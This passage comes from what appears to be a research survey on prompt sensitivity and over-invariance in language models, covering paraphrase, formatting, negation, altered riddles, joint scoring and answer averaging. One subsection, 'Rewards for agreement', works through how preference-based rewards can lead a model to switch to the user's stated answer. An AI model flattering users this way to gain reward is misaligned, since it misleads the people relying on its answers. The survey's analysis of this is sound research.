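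Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured how far typos, formatting slips (such as extra spaces and stray punctuation) and paraphrases moved the internal states of 11 models. The paraphrases replaced one to three words with equivalents chosen by GPT-5.4. In most cases typos moved the internal states furthest, followed by formatting slips and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to typos breaking up tokens, but they did not vary the tokens separately from the spelling.

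Two tests could help show whether typos harm language models because they split tokens. The first compares typos that turn one token into several with typos that produce a different word that is still a single token, such as "form" for "from". If both kinds did equal harm when they were equally hard for a human to read, token splitting would not be the cause. The second test uses models that read individual characters, since a typo cannot split their tokens any further.

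### Internal differences between equivalent prompts

All these explanations imply that equivalent prompts produce different internal states in a model. Several studies have looked for where those differences begin to affect the answer.

Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, changed only the labels in a prompt, such as "Question:". A label could have a space before it, capital letters throughout, or a space after its colon, which gave eight formats. They tested seven models on five benchmarks with greedy decoding. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they also measured three rank correlations, reported here for the layer where each was strongest or for the whole model:

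- Formats that differed in more ways produced internal states that were further apart (0.64 to 0.92, depending on the task).
- Pairs of formats whose states were further apart gave the same answer less often (−0.31 to −0.64).
- Formats that differed in more ways gave the same answer less often (−0.40 to −0.60 in 12 of 17 settings).

The link between internal distance and answers was strongest in the middle layers. According to Kang and colleagues, a change of format disturbs the model's internal states, and this disturbance changes the answer. They call this a deep failure to separate form from meaning.

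The correlations fit that chain but do not establish it, because the researchers did not alter the internal states. A change of format could move the states in one way that affects the answer and in many others that do not, and the total distance would still correlate with flips. A simple classifier could identify the format from the final states with over 99% accuracy, but recording the format is not a fault, because a model needs some record of capital letters to copy a text correctly. Kang and colleagues also found that confident answers were usually more consistent, as one would expect if small disturbances change the answer when the alternatives are close.

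In a small comparison with people, three graduate-level participants answered true-or-false questions in all eight formats. Two were almost perfectly consistent. The third changed answers on 16% of the questions across formats, but on 24% when the format stayed the same, so the inconsistency probably came from lapses of attention.

Liu and Chu offered a mathematical account in April 2026. It uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which estimates how much a function's output changes when its input moves slightly. Let h₀ and h₁ be a model's internal states at some layer for two equivalent prompts, let Δh = h₁ − h₀, and let ∇ be the gradient of the log-probability of an answer y at h₀. Then

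|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≈ |∇ · Δh| ≤ ‖∇‖ ‖Δh‖.

The change in log-probability is at most about the sensitivity of the output (its gradient) times the distance between the states. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance rose from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product still rose. An image network, by contrast, moved images of the same category closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models move equivalent prompts apart, which makes it hard to keep their outputs equal.

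The rising product is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is only an upper limit on the estimated change in log-probability. If Δh is perpendicular to the gradient, the estimated change is zero however large the distance. The actual difference in log-probability between two prompts does not depend on the layer at which one applies the formula, so a limit that rises with depth is getting looser and does not show that the difference is growing. In addition, Liu and Chu scaled the image network's states to equal length before measuring distances, but the formula for language models uses unscaled differences, which can grow simply because the states get larger.

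Some of the measured sensitivity is also correct text prediction. Of the 12 prompt templates, some end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option. A good text predictor should predict a letter next after "Answer:", but not necessarily after the last option. The templates explained more of the variation in the models' outputs than the questions did, and this difference in endings may be one reason.

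Liu and Chu also replaced a layer's internal state for one prompt with its state for an equivalent prompt, then let the remaining layers run. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average gap in log-probability was originally 2.49, equivalent to one wording giving the answer about 12 times the probability of the other. Replacing the state reduced the gap to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at halfway, and 0.73 at three-quarters. This shows that the internal states carry the difference. But copying one prompt's state into another should bring the outputs closer whatever the two prompts mean, and a later copy leaves fewer layers to separate them again, so the result does not show that the difference's growth through the layers causes the sensitivity.

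A study from May 2026 asks which parts of the state change. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, built 1,400 groups of sentences. Each contained an original, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase was "Which language holds official status in France?" and one change of meaning was "What is the national currency of France?" In each group they looked for directions v in the space of internal states that maximize

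λ(v) = (variation along v when the meaning changes) / (variation along v under paraphrase).

They then replaced a state's component along the highest-scoring directions with the corresponding component from another sentence, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Across nine models, the divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it came from the same group but had a different meaning, and 0.97 to 0.99 when it came from another group.

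This helps to reconcile the study with Liu and Chu's result, because two equivalent prompts can be far apart overall and still close along the directions that separate meanings. Paraphrases had a small effect partly because Dasgupta and colleagues chose directions that vary little under paraphrase, although they tested those directions on held-out sentences. Each group also had its own directions, so they have not found one set that represents meaning in general.

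The rest of the state may matter more for explaining flips. Replacing the part outside the chosen directions shifted the output noticeably even when the donor was a paraphrase, and about as much as when the donor had a different meaning. According to the study, that part may still contain some meaning. But if a model's output depends on parts of the state that change under paraphrase, rewording can change the answer even when the model also represents the meaning stably. The study did not test whether these shifts predict actual flips, and this explanation would be much less convincing if they did not.

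A model's answer can change even when its overall process stays stable. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) found that 14 models compress a multiple-choice prompt into a few dominant patterns in their middle layers, then expand it again as they compare the options. The models did this even when the prompts changed form, but altering the internal state of a single option around the compressed stage could still shift which option the model later preferred.

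Knowing where a shift appears does not explain its origin. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four models how far they agreed with political statements, then rewrote the statements. Some rewrites kept the meaning, for example by using the passive voice, and others reversed it. The researchers copied internal states from the run on the original prompt into the run on the rewrite, at the final position only. Copying a middle or late layer's full output usually restored the original distribution of answers. The pattern was similar whether the rewrite kept the meaning or reversed it, even though a reversal should change the answer. The same layers therefore seem to carry both faulty and correct changes. The researchers note that their method finds where an intervention is enough to restore the answer, not where the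 sensitivity originates.

In a few cases, researchers have traced the difference to particular parts of a model. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports that disabling one attention head, a single component of one layer, more than cancelled a Qwen model's loss of confidence when a problem came in a distracting form, without lowering accuracy. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), five wordings of a counting instruction led Llama-3.2-3B to answer 14, 8, 8, 10 and 10, where 10 was correct. Just before a late layer that helps produce the answer, the researchers could read 10 from the internal state both for the original wording, which led to the answer 14, and for a "how many" wording, which led to 10. Something earlier in the network must still have separated the two prompts. This result comes from one small model on one task, but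 it shows that wording can affect which process produces the answer, as well as how close a decision is.

### Rewards for agreement

Assistants may also be sensitive to a user's opinion because developers often train them with rewards based on human preferences. Pres and colleagues note that this can unintentionally reward agreement with the user.

Suppose a response earns 1 point for being right and 0.4 for agreeing with the user, and that answer B is right with probability 0.6 and answer C with probability 0.3. If the user states no opinion, B earns 0.6 points on average and C earns 0.3. Now suppose the user says "I think the answer is C", and that this carries no information about which answer is right. C then earns 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 on average, while B still earns 0.6, so a model that maximizes reward switches to C. Maximizing this reward requires departing from invariance, so more training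 of the same kind would make the problem worse.

Preference training is unlikely to be the only cause. In ordinary text, people who state an opinion often go on to defend it, so a good text predictor should also raise the probability of C after the user names it. To isolate the effect of rewards, a developer could train copies of one model on preferences that differ only in whether raters favoured agreement. If the copies were equally sycophantic, these rewards would not explain the behaviour. Preference training for agreement also explains little about why models' answers change under neutral paraphrases, which express no opinion to agree with.

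### Size, instruction tuning and longer reasoning

The causes of these departures would matter less if larger models or better training removed them. Kang and colleagues compared related models that differ mainly in one respect. The table shows the share of questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, on which a model did not give the same answer in all eight formats.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first | Direct answer after four worked examples |
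|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | not tested | not tested | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 25% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | not tested | 51% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 8% | 4% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama was about half as inconsistent as the 8-billion-parameter version in every column. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model was far less consistent than the pretrained one after worked examples, and slightly less accurate (68% against 72%).

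Huang and colleagues also found that larger models changed sides less often. The highest rate for any of the six kinds of rewrite fell from 27% to 19% between the small and large Gemma models, and from 23% to 14% between the Qwen models. But the larger models gave more neutral or uncertain answers, and the researchers counted a change only when both answers were clear.

When they moved part of a statement to the front, as in "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers should be able to request", the variance due to wording fell from 0.76 in the small Gemma model to 0.42 in the large one. The variance between different statements fell almost as much in proportion, from 2.29 to 1.29, so the ratio of the two stayed at about 0.33. By this measure, the larger model was no less sensitive to the rewrite. It was less sensitive to the passive voice, where the ratio fell from 0.28 to 0.14.

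Increasing model size did not reduce sensitivity to reading order in the range that Ok and Lee tested. Putting the passage last lowered accuracy by 10.7 points for the smallest pretrained Qwen2.5 model and by 16.4 points for the one with seven billion parameters. The drop grew partly because the small model had less accuracy to lose. Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger commercial model, still lost 11.8 points when it answered directly.

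Reasoning before answering roughly halved that loss for the 21 open models, from an average of 14.7 points to 7.5, and cut Gemini's from 11.8 to 2.0. The causal-mask explanation predicts this, because the reasoning tokens come after the whole prompt and can attend to both the passage and the options.

In the formatting tests, reasoning had the opposite effect on the Llama models. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's inconsistency from 10% to 25% while accuracy barely changed (75% to 76%), so lower accuracy was not the reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, trained to imitate a reasoning model, was inconsistent on 51% of questions. Longer reasoning may give a small disturbance more chances to change the answer. If a change of format had an independent 0.1% chance of diverting the argument at each token, it would divert 18% of 200-token arguments. Whether that changes the answer depends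 on how well the model recovers, which may explain why GPT-4o's inconsistency rose only from 7% to 8%. Reasoning therefore seems to help when a direct answer cannot make full use of the prompt, but when it can, extra steps can add inconsistency unless the model reliably corrects its errors.

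## Models that keep their answer when the meaning changes

A model that answers "yes" to every prompt is perfectly invariant, since it satisfies f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g. It is also useless, because its answer stays the same even when a change to the input makes that answer wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use a constant classifier of this kind to argue that a robust model needs accuracy and sensitivity as well as invariance.

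### Two opposite errors

Let y*(x) be the correct answer to x, as before. Suppose that a model answers x correctly, and that someone then changes x into x'. The model can go wrong in two ways:

- **Over-sensitivity:** y*(x') = y*(x), but f(x') ≠ f(x). The correct answer stays the same and the model's answer changes.
- **Over-invariance:** y*(x') ≠ y*(x), but f(x') = f(x). The correct answer changes and the model's answer stays the same.

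Either way, the model's answer to x' is wrong, and the same wrong answer can count as both errors. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to "What is the capital of Germany?" The model is over-sensitive to wording if it answers "Berlin" to "Which city is Germany's capital?", and over-invariant to the change of country if it also answers "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?" *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2018) makes this point about images.

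They also showed how extreme over-invariance can be. They built an image network that discards no information before its final step, so they could run it backwards. They combined the category scores of one photograph with the remaining internal values of another and ran the network backwards from there. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 categories as the first. They blame the training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough clues to predict the label but not for using the rest.

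### Why no fixed distance prevents both errors

Many defences against attacks on image models require the model to give the same label to every image within some distance ε of the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that this requirement cannot prevent a model both from changing its label when the meaning stays the same and from keeping its label when the meaning changes, because distances between images do not match human judgement.

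They call a distance d aligned if every input with the same correct label as x is closer to x than any input with a different one:

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever y*(x₁) = y*(x) and y*(x₂) ≠ y*(x).

Ordinary distances fail this condition. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same distance as adding noise too faint to see.

Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. If d is misaligned at x, some input x₁ has the same label as x but is at least ε* away. A designer can then set the limit in one of two ways:

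- If ε is below ε*, the requirement does not cover x₁, so the model may be over-sensitive there.
- If ε is ε* or more, the requirement covers the nearest input with a different label. A model that satisfies it must get that input wrong, which is over-invariance.

An aligned distance would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the original task. Someone with an aligned distance for images of digits could keep one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest example. This rule would never make a mistake, because an aligned distance by definition puts an image closer to the example of its own digit than to the other nine. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others.

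The proof doesn't rule out distances that are imperfect but useful. It also doesn't show that a model must make one error to avoid the other, since a model that is right on every input makes neither.

### A certified model and altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had trained strongly robust models. For 87% of the test images, one published model had a certificate, meaning a proof that it would still output the original digit if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

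The researchers altered 100 images within that limit. For each one, a program found a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the pixels towards it. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original images.

| | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% of people agreed on a new digit | 37% | 88% |
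| The certified model agreed with people | 60% or 63% | 12% |

Tramèr and colleagues report the first agreement figure as 60% in their introduction and 63% in their results. The model gave the original digit for 96% of the program-altered images, so nearly all of its disagreement with people came from keeping an answer that was no longer correct. Its 12% agreement on the hand-made images is about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof behind the certificate was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people now read as a different digit.

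Comparisons with other networks support the claim of a trade-off. On altered images that people read as a different digit, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five networks designed for robustness agreed 8% to 27% of the time. Agreement also fell as the researchers trained networks to ignore larger changes.

Standard tests had not revealed the problem because MNIST's digits are clean and centred and rarely resemble the altered images. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits, which people still read the same way, brought the robust networks closer to human judgement, but those trained to ignore large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

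### What carries over to text

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found a similar trade-off with words in *Balanced Adversarial Training*. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They also trained some versions on random synonym substitutions, using the SAFER method. They then tested two attacks, one that swaps in synonyms to try to change the model's answer and one that replaces a single word with its opposite to try to leave the answer unchanged. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

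| Model and training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| BERT, synonyms only | 11% | 63% |
| BERT, synonyms and antonyms | 26% | 34% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 31% | 56% |
| RoBERTa, synonyms only | 10% | 67% |
| RoBERTa, synonyms and antonyms | 28% | 33% |

Training on synonyms alone made over-invariance worse. The third method taught the model to represent a sentence similarly to its synonym version and differently from its antonym version. It reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, but protected much less against synonym attacks than training on synonyms alone.

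The absolute rates for antonyms are too high, because some antonym swaps leave the correct answer unchanged. In an example from the paper, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports a conclusion about outdoor activities, and still supports it when "great" becomes "bad".

The mismatch between distance and meaning is at least as bad in text, where adding "not" is a smaller edit than most paraphrases. The proof about aligned distances only partly carries over. It applies to a measure of whether two prompts call for the same answer, but recognizing that two prompts mean the same thing can be much easier. A person can see that two questions about an obscure king are equivalent without knowing the answer. Judging whether a change in meaning also changes the answer takes more knowledge, because questions with different meanings can share an answer, as "What is the capital of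 France?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" do.

The digit experiment also explains little about why today's language models are over-invariant, because developers don't usually train them to ignore every edit below a fixed size. A likelier cause is that the altered prompt closely resembles one that was common in training.

### Programs for altered problems

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for this effect in code. They took 50 programming exercises from LeetCode and altered each one up to ten times in a row. One series of edits deleted words, another replaced ordinary terms with obscure jargon, and a third changed a key word, for instance from "max" to "min". Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 11,853 programs. The researchers ran every program on the tests for the original exercise, so a pass means that the program still solved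 the original problem.

| Edit | Passed, function name kept | Passed, function name replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Changed key word | 46% | 34% |

Ismailov and Asanova report that 85% of programs passed even after 90% of the prompt's text was deleted. They treat this as excessive robustness, but the prompt still included the name of the function to write. A name such as `lengthOfLongestSubstring` nearly describes the task, and a human programmer who saw it in a garbled request might sensibly write the same program. The models also had to return code, so they could not ask what the user meant. The 90% figure is uncertain too, because the detailed method deletes 10% of the remaining tokens at each step, which would leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of them after ten steps.

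The result for changed key words is more worrying, since only 54% of programs appeared to reflect the change when the function kept its original name. But a program counted as reflecting the change if it failed the original tests, which any broken program does, and the models had already failed about 8% to 15% of the unaltered exercises. The test can also understate how often models notice the change, because a prompt that asks for the minimum profit from a function named `maxProfit` contradicts itself, and a model that follows the name has not simply overlooked the edit. When the function had a neutral name, 66% of programs failed the original tests.

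The jargon results are the weakest evidence of over-invariance. One exercise asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. Changing "characters" to "glyphs" or "graphemes" does not move the spaces, so the original program still gives the correct count, but Ismailov and Asanova count that program as a failure to adapt. They told the model that wrote the edits to make the original tests fail but did not check whether each edit did so. They acknowledge that some altered exercises may be compatible with the old tests.

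New tests for each altered exercise would resolve most of this uncertainty. A program that passed the new tests would have adapted, one that passed only the old tests would be over-invariant, and one that failed both would simply be wrong.

### Familiar puzzles with a different answer

Altered riddles provide clearer evidence. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so "Sunday" can simply mean the day. Nine models answered every riddle ten times, and 100 adults answered six riddles each.

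| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models gave a trick answer where a literal one was enough. Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, models completed up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

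People mostly gave the literal answer, even though the question "How is this possible?" suggests a trick and makes it reasonable to look for one. A few altered riddles, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?", are odd enough to make the scoring doubtful. Extended reasoning might also have helped the models detect the change, but they answered without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and usually identified when a riddle no longer had a trick.

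Lower accuracy on altered puzzles can be a sign of over-sensitivity rather than over-invariance. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports almost perfect results on most famous probability puzzles and an average decline of over 20% on disguised versions. Most of the disguises kept the mathematics the same, so failing on them is over-sensitivity. But one version of the Monty Hall problem reversed the correct decision from switching doors to staying, so a model that recalled the famous answer there would be over-invariant. An average over all the altered puzzles doesn't separate these two errors.

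*Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested models on puzzles about what people can work out from one another's knowledge, changing the story and the logic separately. Performance fell sharply when the logic changed. With the new logic, GPT-5 did better in an unfamiliar story than in the classic one, which suggests the familiar story misled it. The smaller GPT-5-nano did better in the classic story.

### Questions with "not" in them

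Negation is one of the simplest ways to change a question's meaning. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) turned questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?" The negated question has many acceptable answers, but "Madrid" is not one of them, so a tester can detect over-invariance without choosing a single correct answer. When they had answered the original question correctly, eight models gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

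Models repeated an answer they were supposed to avoid more often when they were more confident in it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal states of four open models to find out why. Negation weakened the models' retrieval of the original answer and promoted a default answer of the same kind, such as Paris for capitals. This process fails if the original answer remains too strong, and it is more likely to fail if the default is also the answer to avoid, as Paris would be in a question about France.

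These questions are strange, and the rates may be much lower for negations that people actually use. If asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a person might suspect a slip and answer "Madrid", just as we would want a model to do with a typo. The researchers used a model to check that the questions were grammatical and clear, but told it to ignore whether they sounded natural. They did not ask people to answer the questions.

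Negation matters more when the question is about what to do. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a study by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation.

Training a model only to avoid repeating its original answer can lead it to give the wrong kind of answer. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on negated questions from one benchmark and tested it on five others. A standard method that only penalized the original answer raised the share of changed answers from 47% to 89%. But the share of those changed answers that were of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals, fell from 97% to 58%. Their own method strengthens the shift that negation already causes in the model, and requires a larger shift when the model was more confident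 in its original answer. It raised the share of changed answers to 85%, and 98% of those were of the right kind.

### Scoring both kinds of edit

Tests that never change a prompt's meaning can make a fragile method look successful. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied techniques that alter a few of a model's parameters to replace a fact. For example, an edit might change the model's completion of "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" from "French" to "English". Such edits had scored well on the usual tests, which contained no negated prompts. But when Liu and colleagues added "not" to the end of the prompt, the edited models still produced "English". All nine methods they tested failed this way on all four datasets. An edit could pass the usual tests by linking the name to "English" regardless of the rest of the prompt.

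Some directional tests in CheckList use edits that change the meaning. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used such edits to build new tests for ten datasets, drawing on older work with pairs of nearly identical examples. Experts altered existing test examples slightly, usually in ways that changed the correct answer, such as turning "two dogs" into "three dogs" in a description of a picture. Models scored up to 25% lower on the altered examples. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits by hand, because a program that could reliably change the correct answer would usually need to be able to do the task already. Writing about 1,000 examples took roughly a week of one person's work.

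They count a model as consistent on a set only if it is right on every example in it. The same rule can combine both kinds of edit. Let Vᵢ contain question i, its paraphrases and its meaning-changing versions. The joint score over N questions is

J = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(x) = y*(x) for every x in Vᵢ].

Suppose each set contains a yes-or-no question, one paraphrase and one negated version with the opposite answer. The table compares four models.

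| Model | Same answer after paraphrase | Different answer after negation | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes its answer after any edit | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Averaging the two middle columns would give each of the first three models 50%. The first two have a joint score of zero, but that doesn't show that they fail in opposite ways, so a tester should report all three figures. The joint score can't be calculated from the two rates alone. If a model gets every original question right and handles 90% of each kind of edit correctly, its joint score can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how many questions it fails on both kinds of edit. Like accuracy on all wordings, the joint score is comparable only between sets of the same size.

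*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that score how well a caption fits an image, and measures invariance to paraphrase separately from sensitivity to changes in meaning. If s(I, c) is the score for image I and caption c, the invariance error is the average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c')| over paraphrases c'. Sensitivity is how often s(I, c) > s(I, c†), where c† is the caption with an object, colour or number changed to make it wrong.

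Paraphrases and meaning-changing edits should also overlap in size. If every paraphrase changes one word and every meaning-changing edit rewrites the whole sentence, a model can pass by responding only to how much the text changed. Including paraphrases that change many words and one-word edits that reverse the meaning prevents this. As Gardner and colleagues caution about their own sets, a perfect score still cannot prove that the model is right on edits nobody wrote, although a failure does prove that it is wrong somewhere near the original question.

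## Averaging answers over rewordings

Querying a model on several equivalent inputs and combining the answers can make the result depend less on wording, without retraining. If the inputs are all the versions of a question that a group of transformations can produce, the combined answer is exactly invariant to those transformations, however much the individual answers vary.

### The group average

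Let f(x) be a list of numbers, such as the model's probability for each possible answer. A single answer also fits this form if the chosen answer counts as 1 and the others as 0, which turns the average into a vote. The group average is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(g·x),

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. If the same question arrives in another version, h·x, then

f̄(h·x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(g·(h·x)) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f((gh)·x)

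= (1/|G|) Σ_u f(u·x) = f̄(x).

Substituting u for gh gives the second line. Because h has an inverse, gh takes every value in the group exactly once as g runs through the group, so the two sums contain the same terms in a different order. For example, if a model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 with the options in one order and 0.6 after a swap, the average is 0.75 from either starting order.

For an equivariant task, each output must be mapped back before averaging:

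f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g (g')⁻¹·f(g·x).

If the swap moves Paris from A to C, the 0.6 that the model puts on C must be reassigned to A before it is averaged with the 0.9. Without this step, even a model that always names Paris would spread its votes evenly over the four letters, because Paris occupies each position in 6 of the 24 orders. This is why Tahmasebi and Weber's vote over raw letters did no better than guessing.

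### Why repeating one prompt is not enough

A more common way to use extra queries is majority voting, which samples several answers to the same prompt and takes the most frequent one. Tahmasebi and Weber proved that no number of repeated samples can replace rewording in general. Their proof compares two hypothetical models that behave identically on the original prompt but differently on other prompts.

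Suppose both models answer the Paris question in its original order with "Paris" half the time and "Rome" half the time. In the other 23 orders, model 1 always answers "Paris" and model 2 always answers "Rome". The group average gives Paris 23.5/24, or 98%, for model 1 and 2% for model 2. A procedure that queries only the original order gets the same distribution of answers from both models, so it cannot tell them apart. If the two models are equally likely, it gets the averaged answer wrong at least half the time, no matter how many samples it draws or how it decides when to stop.

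The proof uses models invented for the purpose, so it shows only what can happen. It also takes the averaged answer as the target, and that answer may be wrong. Experiments are needed to test whether rewording beats repetition for real models.

### How many rewordings are needed

A full average is impossible for large groups, such as the 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, numberings of a 20-node graph. Tahmasebi and Weber therefore draw a random set S of transformations and average over those. With probability at least 1 − δ,

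relative error ≤ (8/3) √( ln(|G|/δ) / |S| ).

The relative error is the spread of the sampled average divided by the spread of the model's original outputs, with both spreads measured as root mean squares across starting versions. An error of 0.5 means that half of the original sensitivity remains.

The logarithm comes from a standard result about random matrices. Each transformation shuffles the model's |G| outputs, and a |G| × |G| matrix can represent the shuffle. The chance that the average of |S| such matrices misses the full average by t or more is at most

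2|G| exp( −|S|t² / (2 + 2t/3) ).

The size of the group multiplies this chance, while the number of rewordings appears in the exponent, so squaring the size of the group only about doubles the number of rewordings needed.

To get a relative error of ε, the bound asks for

|S| ≥ (64/9) · ln(|G|/δ) / ε².

The logarithm is natural. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, ln(2.4 × 10¹⁸/0.05) is 45.3 for 20 nodes, so |S| is about 1,290. For four answer options, ln(24/0.05) is 6.17 and |S| is about 176. The bound isn't useful in that case, because four options have only 24 orders and querying all of them gives the exact average.

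The bound requires this many rewordings because the same random draw must work for every model, prompt and decoding rule. Some groups do need a number of rewordings that grows with log|G|. Suppose a prompt contains two statements, each of which can read "A is taller than B" or "B is shorter than A", and the only sampled rewording switches both. A model whose answer depends on whether an odd number of statements use "shorter" gives the same answer after that switch, so averaging over the sample removes none of its sensitivity. In general, for n such statements, fewer than n = log₂|G| rewordings leave some possible model as sensitive as before.

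For Qwen2.5-7B on graphs of 8 to 32 nodes, the measured relative error with |S| rewordings stayed within about 10% of 1/√|S|, regardless of graph size. Four rewordings would therefore halve the sensitivity, whereas the bound requires more than a thousand. Random sampling gives this 1/√|S| rate for any fixed model and prompt, so in practice the number of rewordings needed hardly depends on the size of the group.

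### Rewording against repetition at equal cost

Tahmasebi and Weber tested four open models with up to 14 billion parameters, sampling at temperature 0.7 and letting the models reason before answering. They compared 16 answers to one version of a problem with one answer to each of 16 versions. The graphs in the table had 24 nodes for Qwen2.5-7B and 16 for the other models.

| Model and task | One version, 16 answers | 16 versions, one answer each | Gain in points (95% interval) |
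|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all links | 81% | 92% | +10.8 (+3.8 to +18.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all links | 60% | 70% | +10.0 (+2.3 to +18.3) |
| Phi-4-mini, all links | 89% | 99% | +9.7 (+5.5 to +14.0) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, all links | 71% | 69% | −1.9 (−7.5 to +3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one node's links | 40% | 38% | −2.2 (−8.0 to +3.4) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one node's links | 85% | 94% | +9.0 (+2.1 to +17.1) |

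When Qwen2.5-7B counted the links in 24-node graphs, its accuracy levelled off at 89% with 64 answers to one version, but reached 99.5% with answers to 64 versions. With 16 answers, the accuracies were 83% and 100% in this comparison but 81% and 92% in the table, so it is more certain that using different versions helps than how much it helps.

The largest gain was on a puzzle in which Qwen2.5-7B had to name the tallest of 11 people from ten comparisons. The rewordings changed the order of the comparisons and switched between "taller" and "shorter". A single answer was right 51% of the time, compared with 79% for a vote over 16 answers to the same wording and 99% for a vote over answers to 16 rewordings.

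Averaging over orders helped less on ARC-Challenge, although 25.6% of the answers changed under at least one order. Three answers to the original order gave 92.2% accuracy, and four orders gave 93.4%. All 24 orders with three answers each gave 94.8%, barely more than 16 orders did.

A vote can succeed even when most individual answers are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B counted the links in 24-node graphs correctly on only 38% of random versions. With 16 versions per graph, at least one answer was right for 93% of the graphs, and the vote was right for 92%, probably because the wrong counts were spread over many numbers, leaving the correct count as the most common answer.

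Averaging answers over rewordings was reliably better than repeating the same wording in 24 of 98 combinations of model, task and graph size, and reliably worse in 3. In 60 combinations, the model was right more than 40% of the time and changed its answer on more than half of the graphs. These 60 included 20 of the 24 improvements and one of the 3 declines. Averaging over rewordings therefore helps most when a model can do the task but its success depends on which version it receives.

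### A stable average can be wrong

All three losses came from asking whether an 8-node graph contains a closed loop. Qwen2.5-7B was right 76% of the time with one greedy answer, 69% with a vote over 16 repeated answers, and 65% with a vote over 16 versions of the question. On graphs without a loop, it answered "yes" to 62% of the versions. If its answers were independent, a majority vote over 15 versions would be "yes" 83% of the time, and a vote over 101 more than 99% of the time, so adding versions would make the wrong result more likely. Wrong votes on a yes-or-no question all go to the same answer, whereas wrong counts can be split among several numbers.

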